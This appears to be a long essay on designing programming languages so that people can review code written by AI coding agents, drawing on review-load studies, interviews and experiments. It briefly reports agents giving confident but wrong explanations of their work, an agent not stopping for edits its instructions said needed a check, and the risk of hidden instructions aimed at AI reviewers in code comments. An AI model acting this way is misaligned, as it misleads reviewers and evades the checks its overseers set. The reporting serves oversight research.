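# Designing programming languages for human review of machine-generated code: what reviewers can and cannot check

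## Background: code review, effects, capabilities and translated code

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it becomes part of the program. The reviewer accepts the change, rejects it or asks for something different. Teams review code mainly to catch defects, which here means anything in a change that makes the program do what its owner does not want, including something the author left out. For most of the practice's history, both author and reviewer were people, and a reviewer who could not see the reason for a line could ask the author. Now the author may be a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes code over many steps with little human input, and the person who has to approve the change may have had no part in the work. The programming language partly determines how much that person must read and how much they can take as given.

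What the reviewer usually looks at is a diff, a display of the lines that a change removes and adds:

```diff
- return amount * 2 // 100
+ return amount * 3 // 100
```

The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign the new one. Here, a fee has risen from two per cent to three. Most tools show a few unchanged lines around each edit for context and leave out the rest of the program. The reviewer can easily see the new rate, but the diff doesn't show the forty other places that call this function, or a second copy of the old rate in a file the agent never opened.

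### Signatures, effects and pure functions

Programs consist largely of functions, named pieces of code that take inputs and return a result. A function's signature is the line that states its name, inputs and result:

```
fn fee(amount: Int) -> Int
```

So `fee` takes a whole number (an amount in cents, say) and returns a whole number. The body, the code that does the work, comes below. In principle a reader who meets a call to `fee` can rely on the signature and leave the body unopened. In most languages this breaks down, because a body may do more than compute. Here are two versions in Python:

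```python
def fee(amount: int) -> int: return amount * 3 // 100
def fee(amount: int) -> int: print(amount); return amount * 3 // 100
```

The two signatures are identical, but the lower version also prints the amount. Printing is an effect, which is anything a function does besides computing its result. Jane Street's *Effective Programming*, a talk on adding effects to the language OCaml, defines effects similarly, as whatever an observer could notice about running a computation apart from the value it returns. If the lower version sent the amount to a server abroad instead of printing it, its signature would still be the same.

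A function with no effects is called pure. The upper version of `fee` is pure because the same amount always gives the same fee and the call changes nothing outside the function. Reading the clock also counts as an effect, even though it changes nothing, because the result then depends on something other than the inputs.

An effect system is a set of compiler rules that reject a function whose effects exceed those its signature declares. (A compiler is the program that checks source code and translates it into a form that a machine can run.) In Aver, a small language that appeared in February 2026, a function that fetches an exchange rate over the web begins like this:

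```
fn fetchExchangeRate(currency: String) -> Result
    ! [Http.get]
```

The exclamation mark introduces the list of effects. `Result` means the caller gets either a value or an error and has to handle both cases.

### Capabilities and ambient authority

An effect declaration names a kind of action, such as reading from the web. Capabilities concern the particular thing that the code can act on. Compare two ways of saving some text:

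```python
def save(text): open("report.txt", "w").write(text)
def save(out, text): out.write(text)
```

The upper function picks its own file instead of receiving one from its caller. It can do this because the operating system grants permissions to the running program as a whole, and every function inside shares them. Access that code has merely by running is called ambient authority. With a different string in the brackets, the same line could overwrite any file that the program has permission to write to.

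The lower function writes to `out`, which is whatever the caller passed in. In a language built around capabilities, `out` would be a capability, a value that code cannot forge and must hold to reach a resource. In Python, writing only to `out` is just a convention, because the lower function could also call `open`. A designer who wants to guarantee that code reaches resources only through capabilities has to provide them and also remove ambient access, such as an `open` that any code can call.

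Many languages with strict rules also have an escape hatch, a feature that lets code bypass a rule the compiler otherwise enforces. Rust's `unsafe` keyword, for example, permits memory operations that the compiler would normally reject, though reviewers can at least search for the keyword.

### Translated code and specifications

Most compilers emit machine code, and almost nobody reads it. A transpiler is a compiler whose output is source code in another programming language, which people can read if they choose. That output is called translated code. TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, is the most familiar case:

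```
const fee = (amount: number): number => amount * 0.03;   // TypeScript, as written
const fee = (amount) => amount * 0.03;                   // JavaScript, as translated
```

The two lines behave the same when they run, but the translation drops the statement that `amount` is a number. Languages for AI systems are often translated into an existing language because it already has good compilers and libraries. Willison (2026), in *jordanhubbard/nanolang*, describes NanoLang, a language that compiles to C. Jordan Hubbard, a co-founder of the FreeBSD operating system, released it in January 2026. Aver's compiler can produce a Rust project. A reviewer of code in such a language can read either the source or the translated output, and the two may not contain the same information.

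A specification is a statement of what the code should do. It can take the form of examples, of contracts (conditions on a function's inputs and result, for instance that the amount is positive and the fee never exceeds it) or of laws that should hold for every value. Aver's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms' *Aver* (2026) reproduces, has both of these lines:

```
charge("bob", 0) => Result.Err("Cannot charge zero")
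add(a, b) => add(b, a)
```

The line about Bob is an example, one input with its expected result. The line about `add` is a law that the order of the two numbers makes no difference. A tool can run the function against either line and report a disagreement, but it cannot detect a mistake in the line itself. In the same documentation, the example `charge("x", -1) => Result.Ok("txn-x--1")` shows a charge for a negative amount succeeding. The check passes because the code and the example agree, but anyone who runs a payment service would still want to ask about it.

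### Why a language can help a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer wants to be sure that a change cannot send customer data over the network. In Python, they would have to read each function the change calls, then the functions those call, and follow the calls down into the libraries. This work grows with the program, and one overlooked call invalidates the conclusion. With an effect system, the compiler checks these calls on every build, and the reviewer reads a signature. The main benefit a language can offer a reviewer is that nobody has to establish by reading what the compiler guarantees everywhere. The compiler also applies the same check to the four-hundredth function as to the first, whereas a reviewer's attention may flag.

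Leaving a feature out of a language can provide a similar guarantee. Vyper is a language for smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on the Ethereum blockchain. Its designers excluded recursion (functions that call themselves) and loops without a fixed maximum, so, according to Vyper's *Overview*, every call has a calculable upper bound on gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. They also left out operator overloading, which lets a program redefine symbols such as `*`. Python allows it and does not enforce the `int` in a signature when the program runs. The upper `fee` function is therefore pure only if its callers pass plain integers, which someone would have to check in Python but not in Vyper.

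This kind of help is limited to facts that the language can express. An Aver signature can contain `Http.get` but not the address that the request goes to, so a reviewer who reads only the signature does not know where the data goes. A separate policy file can list the permitted hosts, disk paths and environment settings. The documentation on Ecosyste.ms presents the signature and the policy file as separate controls, one for the kind of access and one for the destination. Neither the signature nor the policy file can show whether three per cent is the rate the business agreed to.

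The guarantee also depends on the trusted base: the compiler, libraries and runtime (the support code that runs alongside a program) that must be correct for the language's guarantees to hold. A fault there can affect every program that relies on it, even when the source code looks sound. For a time, Vyper's compiler mistranslated a protection that contracts stated correctly. Trusted bases also differ in how hard people have tried to break them. Aver's includes its own type checker, a runtime library shared by two of its ways of running code, and the Rust compiler when a program ships as Rust. At the end of April 2026, two months after the project's creation, Ecosyste.ms listed 31 stars and no forks for it on the code-hosting site GitHub. Stars are a crude measure, but these figures suggest that few outsiders have used Aver enough to find its faults. A guarantee from a compiler with so little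 use deserves less weight than the same guarantee from one with decades of industrial use.

### Ada and Vyper: older designs for the reader

Language designers were designing for the reader long before coding agents existed. *Evolution of Ada 95* recounts that Ada came out of requirements the United States Department of Defense issued in the 1970s and became an American national standard in 1983. In *Design Goals and Sources*, a section of the 1983 reference manual, the designers wrote that they had put program readability ahead of ease of writing. Ada programmers must therefore declare every variable and give its type, and because the type never changes, the compiler can check that each operation suits it. The designers also avoided notations they considered error-prone and preferred English-like constructions to encoded ones. They wrote that they were concerned with efficiency too, and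 rejected constructs that would have needed excessive machine resources.

Their reason was maintenance. They also expected people to increasingly build programs from components that others had produced independently. An agent's change is similar, since someone who did not write it has to maintain it.

Vyper's current principles, much like Ada's, place simplicity for the reader above convenience for the writer. Its designers had earlier stated a stronger aim, that it should be "maximally difficult to write misleading code". Ada's manual is concerned with well-meaning authors who make mistakes, but a smart contract's author may want to fool its readers, who include strangers deciding whether to trust it with their money. Several of Vyper's exclusions fit this aim. Vyper has no modifiers, which in other contract languages attach checks to a function from elsewhere in the file, so every check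 sits inline where the reader can see it. It also excludes class inheritance, which can leave a reader unsure which code will run, and inline assembly, a common way to bypass a language's restrictions.

Agent-written code falls somewhere between these cases. An agent may not intend to deceive anyone, but wrong code that looks plausible misleads reviewers just as effectively as deliberate deception. The older Vyper principle is therefore the more useful of the two here, though both only state what the designers intended. Reviewers may still miss defects in a language that its designers find readable.

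### Languages made for agents

In June 2025, Hacker News user baijum asked in *Do we need a language designed specifically for AI code generation?* (2025) what a language would look like if it were designed for AI systems to write and humans to review. His suggestions included a single way to write each loop and an explicit `none` for a function without inputs. One reply objected that models learn from large quantities of existing code, which a new language lacks, and that they would make errors in any language. baijum conceded that errors would remain, but argued that a language without default behaviours would turn a model's omissions into visible compiler errors instead of faults that might go unnoticed in the running program. In *a language for agents* (2026), Armin Ronacher is more hopeful about the shortage of training code. He argues that new languages can succeed despite it if they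 offer enough value and build on familiar syntax that models already handle well.

By then people were building such languages at a fair pace. PulseAugur's *Seventeen AI agent programming languages emerge in three distinct categories* reports that an essay by Alasdair Allan counted seventeen in six months. PulseAugur's *New catalog details 21 AI agent programming languages in 3 camps* reports that the community-edited catalogue that followed in May 2026 had 21 that had emerged since late 2025. Allan, who built one of the languages, Vera, sorts the languages into three groups by what their designers think goes wrong when a model writes code.

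Designers in the syntactic group attribute models' errors to the notation. If models make mistakes with symbols whose meaning depends on context, the remedy is a notation in which each symbol has one meaning. NERD uses keywords in place of operators, and X07 programs are structured JSON data instead of ordinary program text. These designs may reduce the number of errors, but a simpler notation does not by itself catch those that remain.

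Designers in the verification group assume that models will keep making mistakes, and they want the compiler to find them. They use contracts, effect systems and automatic provers, most of which predate language models by decades. The group includes Vera and MoonBit, which dates from 2023 and is by far the most established. Prove also belongs to the group, but its author uses the same tools to make the language hard for AI systems to write, and its licence forbids training on it.

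Projects in the orchestration group focus less on the language than on the order in which agents act, the limits on what they can access and the points at which a human must approve. Boruna, for example, is aimed at regulated industries and keeps tamper-evident records of each run, which an auditor can replay.

None of this shows whom a language is designed for, which matters more to a reviewer than the group it belongs to. Many of the languages listed here are designed for the model that writes the code. A heading in the March 2026 announcement of *The Mog Programming Language* describes its syntax as one only an AI could love. Mog's full description takes up about 3,200 tokens (the word fragments that models process), short enough to fit in a model's context while it writes. Some choices made for the model also help human readers. Mog has no rules about which operation comes first, so the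 writer must add brackets, as in `(a + b) * c`, which make the order clear to the reader.

The two interests conflict in Vera, which has no variable names. A Vera function refers to its inputs by type and position, as in `@Int.0`, on the theory that models make mistakes with names. Without names, a human reader loses the only hint that one integer is a fee and another is an account number. Aver keeps variable names, although it is also in the verification group.

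Fewer languages are designed for the person who reads the code, and that reader is not always a programmer. ACM Queue describes Universalis, whose scripts look like ordinary prose with small embedded formulas, so that a subject-matter expert can read machine-written code. Aver and Jacquard come closer to what a code reviewer needs.

Aver has no loops, exceptions or `if`. In *A prompt is a request. A language is the law*, Teżewski explains that he deliberately made it inconvenient to write by hand, betting that AI systems will write the long-winded code and people will review it. Aver source files state effects, expected behaviour and the reasons for design decisions next to the code they concern.

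Jacquard is also a language for code that AI systems write and people review. A function's signature shows its effects on the outside world. A program needs explicit permission to access files or the network, and the same code can run against the real network, a scripted imitation or a recording of earlier traffic.

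## What a reviewer must establish when an agent wrote the code

Before approving a change, a reviewer must be reasonably sure that the changed program will do what its owner wants and nothing the owner would object to. This is true whoever wrote the code, but agents produce more of it, and the reviewer loses much of the help that comes from knowing and questioning a colleague.

### More code for each reviewer

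The most detailed figures on volume come from a single company. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software firm told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the firm's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. (A pull request is a change that someone submits for review before it is merged into the program.) Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and their median length rose from 35 changed lines to 61. By the end of the study, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes.

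The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The median reviewer commented on roughly three pull requests a month throughout, and approved about twice as many as before without commenting. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention and to have approved most of the extra work without close review.

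Yet the merge rate fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues are right not to conclude from this that thinner review did no harm. The merge rate is a product of review, so a team that approves everything unread will have a high one. A revert happens only if someone notices a defect, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. A defect that sends data to the wrong place without causing an error may never lead to one. The share of reverts also fell even though their number rose. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, while all pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8.

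The researchers also found that in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature, though the data did not show whether a fix touched the same files. Together, these findings are decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they are little help in judging whether reviewers still catch what they used to catch.

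This company had unlimited AI budgets and a public target, so the load elsewhere is probably lighter. Public data conflict even on whether review is increasing or decreasing. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, and that by early 2026 this share had fallen towards the steady figure for human-written ones, about 14 per cent. In its data, whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's work depends on whether the person who launched the agent counts as the work's author or its reviewer.

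*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and reports a median gap of 8.1 percentage points between the review rates of AI-written and other changes, but the gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests get less discussion, whereas *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents it covers get more comments than human ones. The doubled load at one company is well documented, but it is still unclear how much scrutiny the average agent-written change now gets.

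### Code without an author to ask

Counts of pull requests don't capture everything a reviewer loses. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers, and nearly all used agents several times a week. A sample like this can't show how common a habit is, but the developers described their work in useful detail.

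An agent may have no stable reason for what it wrote. One interviewee described an agent that made an important technical decision in one part of a project and hours later made a different one elsewhere. A reviewer can ask the agent for an explanation, but the answer is newly generated text that may not match what happened. Another interviewee estimated that about a tenth of the explanations were wrong and said the agent sounded just as confident when giving them, so a reviewer has to check the explanation as well as the code.

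Reviewers of human code also pick up signs of carelessness, such as a leftover debugging line or a comment that stops halfway, and slow down when they see them. An agent's mistakes tend to sit in code as tidy as everything around them. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) has a very small example. The author asked three models from three companies to translate a C function that adds one to a whole number into Python, and all three gave the same answer:

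```python
def increment(n: int) -> int:
    return n + 1
```

An `int` in C has a maximum value, and the language does not define what happens beyond it, while Python's integers keep growing. If another part of the system relies on the number fitting into four bytes, the translation has introduced a defect, but it looks like a faithful copy and nothing in these two lines would prompt a reviewer to ask about it.

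Before building the coding agent *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 software engineers, 20 of whom had programmed for at least eight years. The most common leading concern was subtle bugs that pass review, which thirteen engineers named. Ten named security vulnerabilities. The survey recorded opinions about risk and did not count actual bugs.

Tests help less than they seem to when the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests. If the agent misreads a request, it is likely to put the misreading into both, and the tests will pass. The negative charge in Aver's documentation passes its check for a similar reason. Several of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed nevertheless treated passing tests as a guarantee, because test results are much quicker to read than code. One said that developers could stop looking at the source if people took full responsibility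 for the test cases. That could work, but somebody would have to review the tests as carefully as they would have reviewed the code.

Finally, people learn how a program works by writing it. One interviewee who wanted to change a font size in agent-written code spent a long time working out how the code fitted together. In the survey by Shukla and colleagues, 12 of the 21 engineers were concerned about losing their understanding of the code they are responsible for. In the interviews, one developer described shipping a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". A reviewer in that position can confirm that the code resembles other Go code, but this is weak evidence that the code is correct.

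That case matters to anyone designing a new language for agents to write, because if agents write nearly all the code, most reviewers will never have learned the language by writing it. Aver is deliberately inconvenient to write by hand, so its reviewers will tend to start in the same position as the Go developer.

### Hours needed and hours available

If each developer at the company reviews as many pull requests as they write, and every pull request has the median length, then each would have reviewed roughly 171 lines a week in early 2025 and 624 in April 2026.

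We assume that a reviewer reads 200 lines an hour when reading only the diff, and 100 when also opening the functions that the change calls. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), citing a study at Google, reports that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working time on reviewing. That is four to six hours in a 40-hour week.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
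| Pull requests per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed | 35 | 61 |
| Lines per week | 171 | 624 |
| Hours per week at 200 lines an hour | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Hours per week at 100 lines an hour | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| The same, with one complete second reading | 3.4 | 12.5 |
| Hours available | 4–6 | 4–6 |

The bottom row of reading times is there because of a complaint from the interviews. When a developer asks an agent to fix something, the agent may also alter other parts of the code, so the developer feels obliged to reread the whole change.

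In early 2025, even a slow, careful reader who made a second pass had time to spare. By April 2026, a quick reader can still keep up, but the slow one runs out of time before requesting any corrections. The estimate is probably low, since a few very large pull requests would push the average length well above the median. A team could absorb some of the extra work, though, if it spread reviewing evenly and accepted some increase in reviewing time.

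A language can shorten review by making some lines unnecessary to read or by making the rest faster to read. It can also lengthen review. If a language needs twice as many lines for the same job, on the assumption that agents can easily write them, reviewers must be able to read those lines twice as fast to finish in the same time.

### Whether people should still read the code

Some developers still read everything. "I read every single line. I approve every single line," one told Dhanorkar and colleagues. This developer works on part of a larger system, and colleagues in meetings make decisions that depend on somebody knowing exactly how the code works. Reading every line seems a reasonable aim for such systems.

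Reviewers may not be able to keep reading all the code. Prasad, Austen and colleagues also want humans involved, but they argue that what a tool asks of them must be both "meaningful" and "moderate". People who face too many questions, or questions too abstract to judge, end up confirming without thinking, as they already do with security warnings and medical alerts. Someone who insists on full reading can consistently answer that the team should merge less code, which would balance the budget above again. But the company would then lose much of the speed for which it brought in agents, so few managers are likely to choose this option.

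Other developers put their effort in before the agent writes anything. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe developers who write standing instructions, list things the agent must never delete, draft a plan with the agent and split the task into pieces small enough to test separately. These developers then judge the result by how it behaves. Stannard, in *Software 2.0*, defends this approach for a security-critical project, a library that analyses shell commands and supports another program's policy checks. Stannard says the project would not exist if it had required reading the code. When the library gets a command wrong, Stannard analyses the failure and feeds it back into the process that produces the next version, which takes a day or two.

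This seems a sensible way to build something whose mistakes show up in use, as a misread shell command does at least sometimes. It works much less well for defects that cause no visible failure, because nobody collects them as cases to learn from.

Several interviewees judged the agent's output by the quality of its plan, but an agent may not follow its plan. In a small test by Shukla and colleagues, the coding agent Claude Code had written instructions to check with the developer before certain kinds of edit. An AI judge decided that four of the eleven edits called for a check, and Claude Code stopped for two of them. Hedwig, which enforces its rules outside the model, stopped for all four and for two others that did not need it. With only eleven edits and simulated developers, the test is weak evidence about either tool, but it illustrates the difference between telling an agent about a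 limit and enforcing one. Compilers also enforce limits. ploeh blog's *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* argues that a strict type system would be worth having even if no human read the code, because it excludes whole categories of error.

Monperrus goes furthest, arguing that mandatory human review should end for most changes. He says agents can now find defects, enforce style and explain changes to the team more cheaply than people can. He also says human review of agent-written code gives only an appearance of safety, because real scrutiny would take too long and reviewers therefore approve code that looks plausible and passes its tests. He would have an independent agent review each change and call in a human when it is uncertain or when the change crosses a stated risk threshold. People would still review high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated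 code for which a named person must answer.

His description of human review fits the measurements by He and colleagues quite well. His claim that agents can take over has weaker support. It comes from a position paper with no new experiment, and the paper's main benchmark, SWE-bench, tests whether agents can resolve reported issues in existing projects. That is a different task from noticing an unreported problem in someone else's change.

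An AI reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the agent whose work it checks. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of defects. If their misses are independent, only 9 per cent of defects get past both (0.3 × 0.3), but if they miss the same defects, 30 per cent still get through and the second review adds nothing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family are close to the second case because they share training data and design. Without an outside specification, an AI reviewer also has only the code itself to check against.

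Monperrus accepts that agents may share blind spots and proposes using several agents built on different models. The evidence for this is mildly encouraging. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written work, a third of them code. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the work together found 42.7 per cent of the errors. One such review plus one by another company's model still found only 56.7 per cent. But this mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the improvement may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Song also reports faults in the records and excluded one run of doubtful origin.

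Reviewers also cannot count on models' errors becoming less alike as the models improve. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues. On one collection of benchmarks, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, and the errors of larger, more accurate models were more alike. These were largely multiple-choice questions, so the figure may not carry over to code review, although the three identical translations of `increment` suggest that it might.

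An AI reviewer that can edit code can also break it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write solutions to 116 programming problems, then had a model review the solutions and rewrite any it chose to, without running any code. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed drafts by GPT-5.5, the share of correct programs rose from 71.6 to 89.7 per cent. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, the share fell from 91.4 to 82.8 per cent, because GPT-5.5 broke more programs than it fixed. When each model reviewed its own drafts, GPT-5.5's share rose to 84.5 per cent and Claude's did not change. The damage may be partly due to a tendency to find fault with correct code, which *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also reports.

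AI review therefore looks useful as an additional check, particularly with a capable reviewer, but the evidence does not support replacing human reviewers with it. Monperrus himself notes that somebody could hide instructions to the AI reviewer in a comment or other text in the code, and that no complete defence exists. He also leaves to humans any change whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has received. The dispute is largely about how many changes are of this kind.

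### The payment example

These responses, and the language features in later sections, are easier to compare against particular defects. The following example is constructed, not written by an agent, and contains more defects in a few lines than a reviewer would normally see.

A company's shop lists its prices in dollars. Someone asks an agent to charge customers in euros, using an exchange rate that the program fetches from a rate service. The agent adds two functions. The letters on the right label the defects and would not appear in a real diff.

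```diff
+def fetch_rate(account):
+    env = dict(os.environ)                                        # B
+    http.post("https://stats.example/log", {"account": account})  # A
+    return Decimal(http.get("https://rates.example/eur", env["RATES_KEY"]))
+
+def charge_in_euros(account, prices):                             # C, E
+    rate = fetch_rate(account)
+    total = sum(round(price * rate, 2) for price in prices)       # D
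+    return gateway.charge(account, total, "EUR")
```

**Defect A** sends the customer's account number to a second host, which has nothing to do with exchange rates.

In **Defect B**, the code copies the whole environment, the settings a program receives from the operating system, although the function needs only one key. The environment often holds passwords for other services, and any later line that logs `env` or passes it on would expose them all.

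**Defect C** accepts negative amounts, so a price of minus 50 dollars would go to the payment provider as a negative charge.

**Defect D** rounds each price to the cent before adding them up. The company's accountants round only the total, but nobody wrote that rule down. With three items at $1.03 and a rate of 0.85, the function charges €2.64 where the accountants expect €2.63.

**Defect E** charges the customer twice if the request is retried. A phone that loses its connection after sending a payment gets no confirmation that the payment went through, so it sends the payment again. The usual remedy is to attach an identifier to each request so that the provider can recognise a repeat. This function neither takes nor sends one.

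The agent might also write a test that checks that one item at $10 and a rate of 0.85 produces a charge of €8.50. This test would pass with all five defects in place. Tests of this kind usually replace the network with a stand-in, so even the message to the second host would not make the test fail.

Python's own checks would not reject any of this. The table compares what a compiler could do, in a language with suitable rules, with what a person could learn from the diff.

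| Defect | What a compiler could establish | What a reader can see in the diff |
|---|---|---|
| A: second host | That the code reaches only permitted hosts, if the rules cover destinations | The extra address |
| B: whole environment | That the code reads only permitted settings, if the rules cover them one by one | The copy of `os.environ` |
| C: negative amounts | That every amount is positive, once someone has stated this requirement | A missing check |
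| D: rounding | Nothing, while the rule is unwritten | The rounding, but not that it is wrong |
| E: double charge | That each charge carries an identifier, if `gateway.charge` requires one | A missing identifier |

A compiler is best suited to catching A and B. A careful reader could also find them here, but only because the agent wrote both lines into the diff. If the agent had instead called a library that contacts the second host, the diff would show an ordinary-looking call, while a compiler that checks every function could still reject it. But the compiler would miss A if its rule covered only whether a function uses the network, because the task itself requires the network.

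C and E are omissions, so a reader has to think of something that isn't on the screen to find them. Agents may be particularly prone to C. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, analysed 86,726 samples of generated code that had failed to compile or run and observed that generated code often omits basic input validation. They selected only failing code, so their study doesn't show how often working code has the same problem. Even a reader who notices the missing identifier in E can't be certain of the consequence, because the payment provider may discard repeats in some other way, and the repository doesn't record the provider's behaviour.

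D is different because no text in the repository shows that anything is wrong. Rounding each price is an ordinary choice that some companies make. As ploeh blog points out, no language protects against a misunderstanding of what the customer wanted. An AI reviewer from any company, even with access to every file, is no better placed to notice the problem than the agent that wrote the code. A person who has worked with the accountants might spot it in seconds if they look at that line. Once that person writes the rule down, for instance as an example in which three items at $1.03 must come to €2.63, a tool can test the function against it and report the extra cent.

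## How well human reviewers find defects

How well review works depends on how often reviewers look at the right line and see what is wrong with it. Researchers usually measure this by planting defects in a program and comparing them with the defects reviewers report.

### Recall and false alarms

Suppose a researcher plants ten defects and a reviewer reports eight problems, five of which are planted defects. The reviewer's recall, the share of defects they found, is 50 per cent. The other three reports are false alarms because they describe things that are not defects. Both numbers are needed to judge a reviewer, who could reach 100 per cent recall by objecting to every line or avoid false alarms by approving everything.

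Planting ten defects in one program also makes false alarms look like a smaller share of reports than they would be at work. If the same reviewer read ordinary code of the same length with one defect in it, they would find the defect about half the time. If their habits stayed the same, they would still raise three false alarms, so on average six out of seven of their reports would be wrong. Whoever has to follow up those reports may well start to ignore them.

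Recall describes single defects, but a reviewer approves a whole change. Assume that the author fixes every defect the reviewer finds, and that the reviewer then approves the change without rereading it. If the reviewer finds each defect with probability r, independently of the others, they find all n defects with probability rⁿ. The chance that they approve the change with at least one defect left in it is therefore 1 − rⁿ:

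| Recall per defect | 1 defect | 2 defects | 5 defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 97% |
| 70% | 30% | 51% | 83% |
| 90% | 10% | 19% | 41% |

The payment example has five defects. A reviewer with a recall of 50 per cent would almost certainly miss at least one, and would need a recall of 87 per cent for an even chance of finding all five. If the compiler rejected the second host and the copied environment, the reviewer would have three defects left to find. At 50 per cent recall, the average number missed would fall from 2.5 to 1.5, but the chance of missing at least one would fall only from 97 to 88 per cent. A designer who wants reviewers to approve only code without defects also has to help them find the defects the compiler can't.

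Real reviews can go better or worse than this. Finding one serious defect may prompt a reviewer to check the rest of the change again and find more. But an agent's corrections may introduce new defects after the review.

### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

Two reviewers who each find half the defects would together find three quarters if their misses were independent, but in practice some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose that five of the ten planted defects are easy and five are hard, and that each reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of finding each easy one and a 10 per cent chance of finding each hard one. Each reviewer still finds five defects on average. Together they find 99 per cent of the easy ones (1 − 0.1²) and 19 per cent of the hard ones (1 − 0.9²), for an average of 5.9 defects rather than 7.5.

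The reviewers in this calculation never confer, and they miss some of the same defects only because those defects are hard for both to find. In a real team the overlap could be larger, since colleagues share assumptions about the program and each may read less carefully knowing that the other will also review it.

A second reviewer helps more if they can easily check things the first reviewer finds hard. In the payment example, one of the company's accountants would find the rounding easy to check, provided they could read the code.

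### People reviewing generated code

Few published experiments, if any, have measured how many defects people find in changes that a coding agent wrote. *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang and colleagues, 2024) comes fairly close. The researchers asked 28 people to check and repair code from GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a developer types, and told one group where the code came from. That group searched more, did better at the task and had a higher mental workload. The other participants often didn't notice that an AI had written the code. But repairing code is easier in one respect than approving it, because a person can rewrite a doubtful passage without deciding whether it was wrong.

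The label itself may therefore matter. To isolate its effect, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used only human-written code. The 32 participants worked in software at 20 organisations and had seven years of experience on average. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, which the researchers had adapted from open-source code written before ChatGPT and Copilot came out. In some passages, a comment attributed the code to a fictional AI tool and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Some participants saw a passage with this comment and others saw it without, so the code itself could not explain a difference in how they read it.

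An eye tracker recorded how long each participant's gaze rested on a passage and how far it jumped between rests. The label added five seconds to the time spent on a six-line passage, which took about 15 seconds without it. It added 15 seconds, or 60 per cent, on a more complex 25-line passage, and made no meaningful difference on very short ones. The label did not change the length of the jumps, which tend to be shorter when people read more closely. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but by this measure they spent longer on it without reading it more closely.

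It is unknown whether the extra time helped the participants find faults, because the researchers planted faults in all four files but did not score who found them. They also told the participants that they would not assess performance. They cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, but people may also look longer at a line because they have already noticed something odd about it.

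Twelve of the 32 also said they applied different criteria to labelled code. Those who trusted AI systems more expected sound logic and checked style and consistency, while those who trusted them less concentrated on the logic. The two groups would probably find different defects in the same labelled change. A game developer explained that strangely complex code probably has a reason behind it if a person wrote it, but just looks strange if an AI system did. That suspicion is useful when code is odd, but it doesn't help a reviewer notice a missing check in a tidy function.

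Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, and seven of them treated it at least partly as a requirement to check the code against. Checking code this way seems a good habit, though it would not have caught the rounding in the payment example, because the request did not mention rounding.

Khojah and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers who believed that a patch was machine-generated shifted their attention from the code to the tests. If the agent also wrote the tests, they would be poor evidence that the code is correct.

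Reviewers also need to understand the program around a change, and there is evidence that working with an agent harms this understanding. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files and showed each edit as a diff to accept or reject. The other half used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. Afterwards the students answered twelve questions about their own code.

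The agent users finished faster and built more accurate websites, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, which is conventionally considered a large effect. When everyone then had to extend their own website without the agent, the agent users did slightly better, apparently because they started with better websites. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent users did worse.

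Half of the questions tested what students remembered of their code, but a reviewer has the code on the screen. The questions most like review asked how the website would behave if a given snippet changed, and this was the only one of the four kinds on which agent users did not do clearly worse. The study therefore supports the claim that people know less about a program when an agent wrote it, but it is weak evidence that they will miss more defects in a diff.

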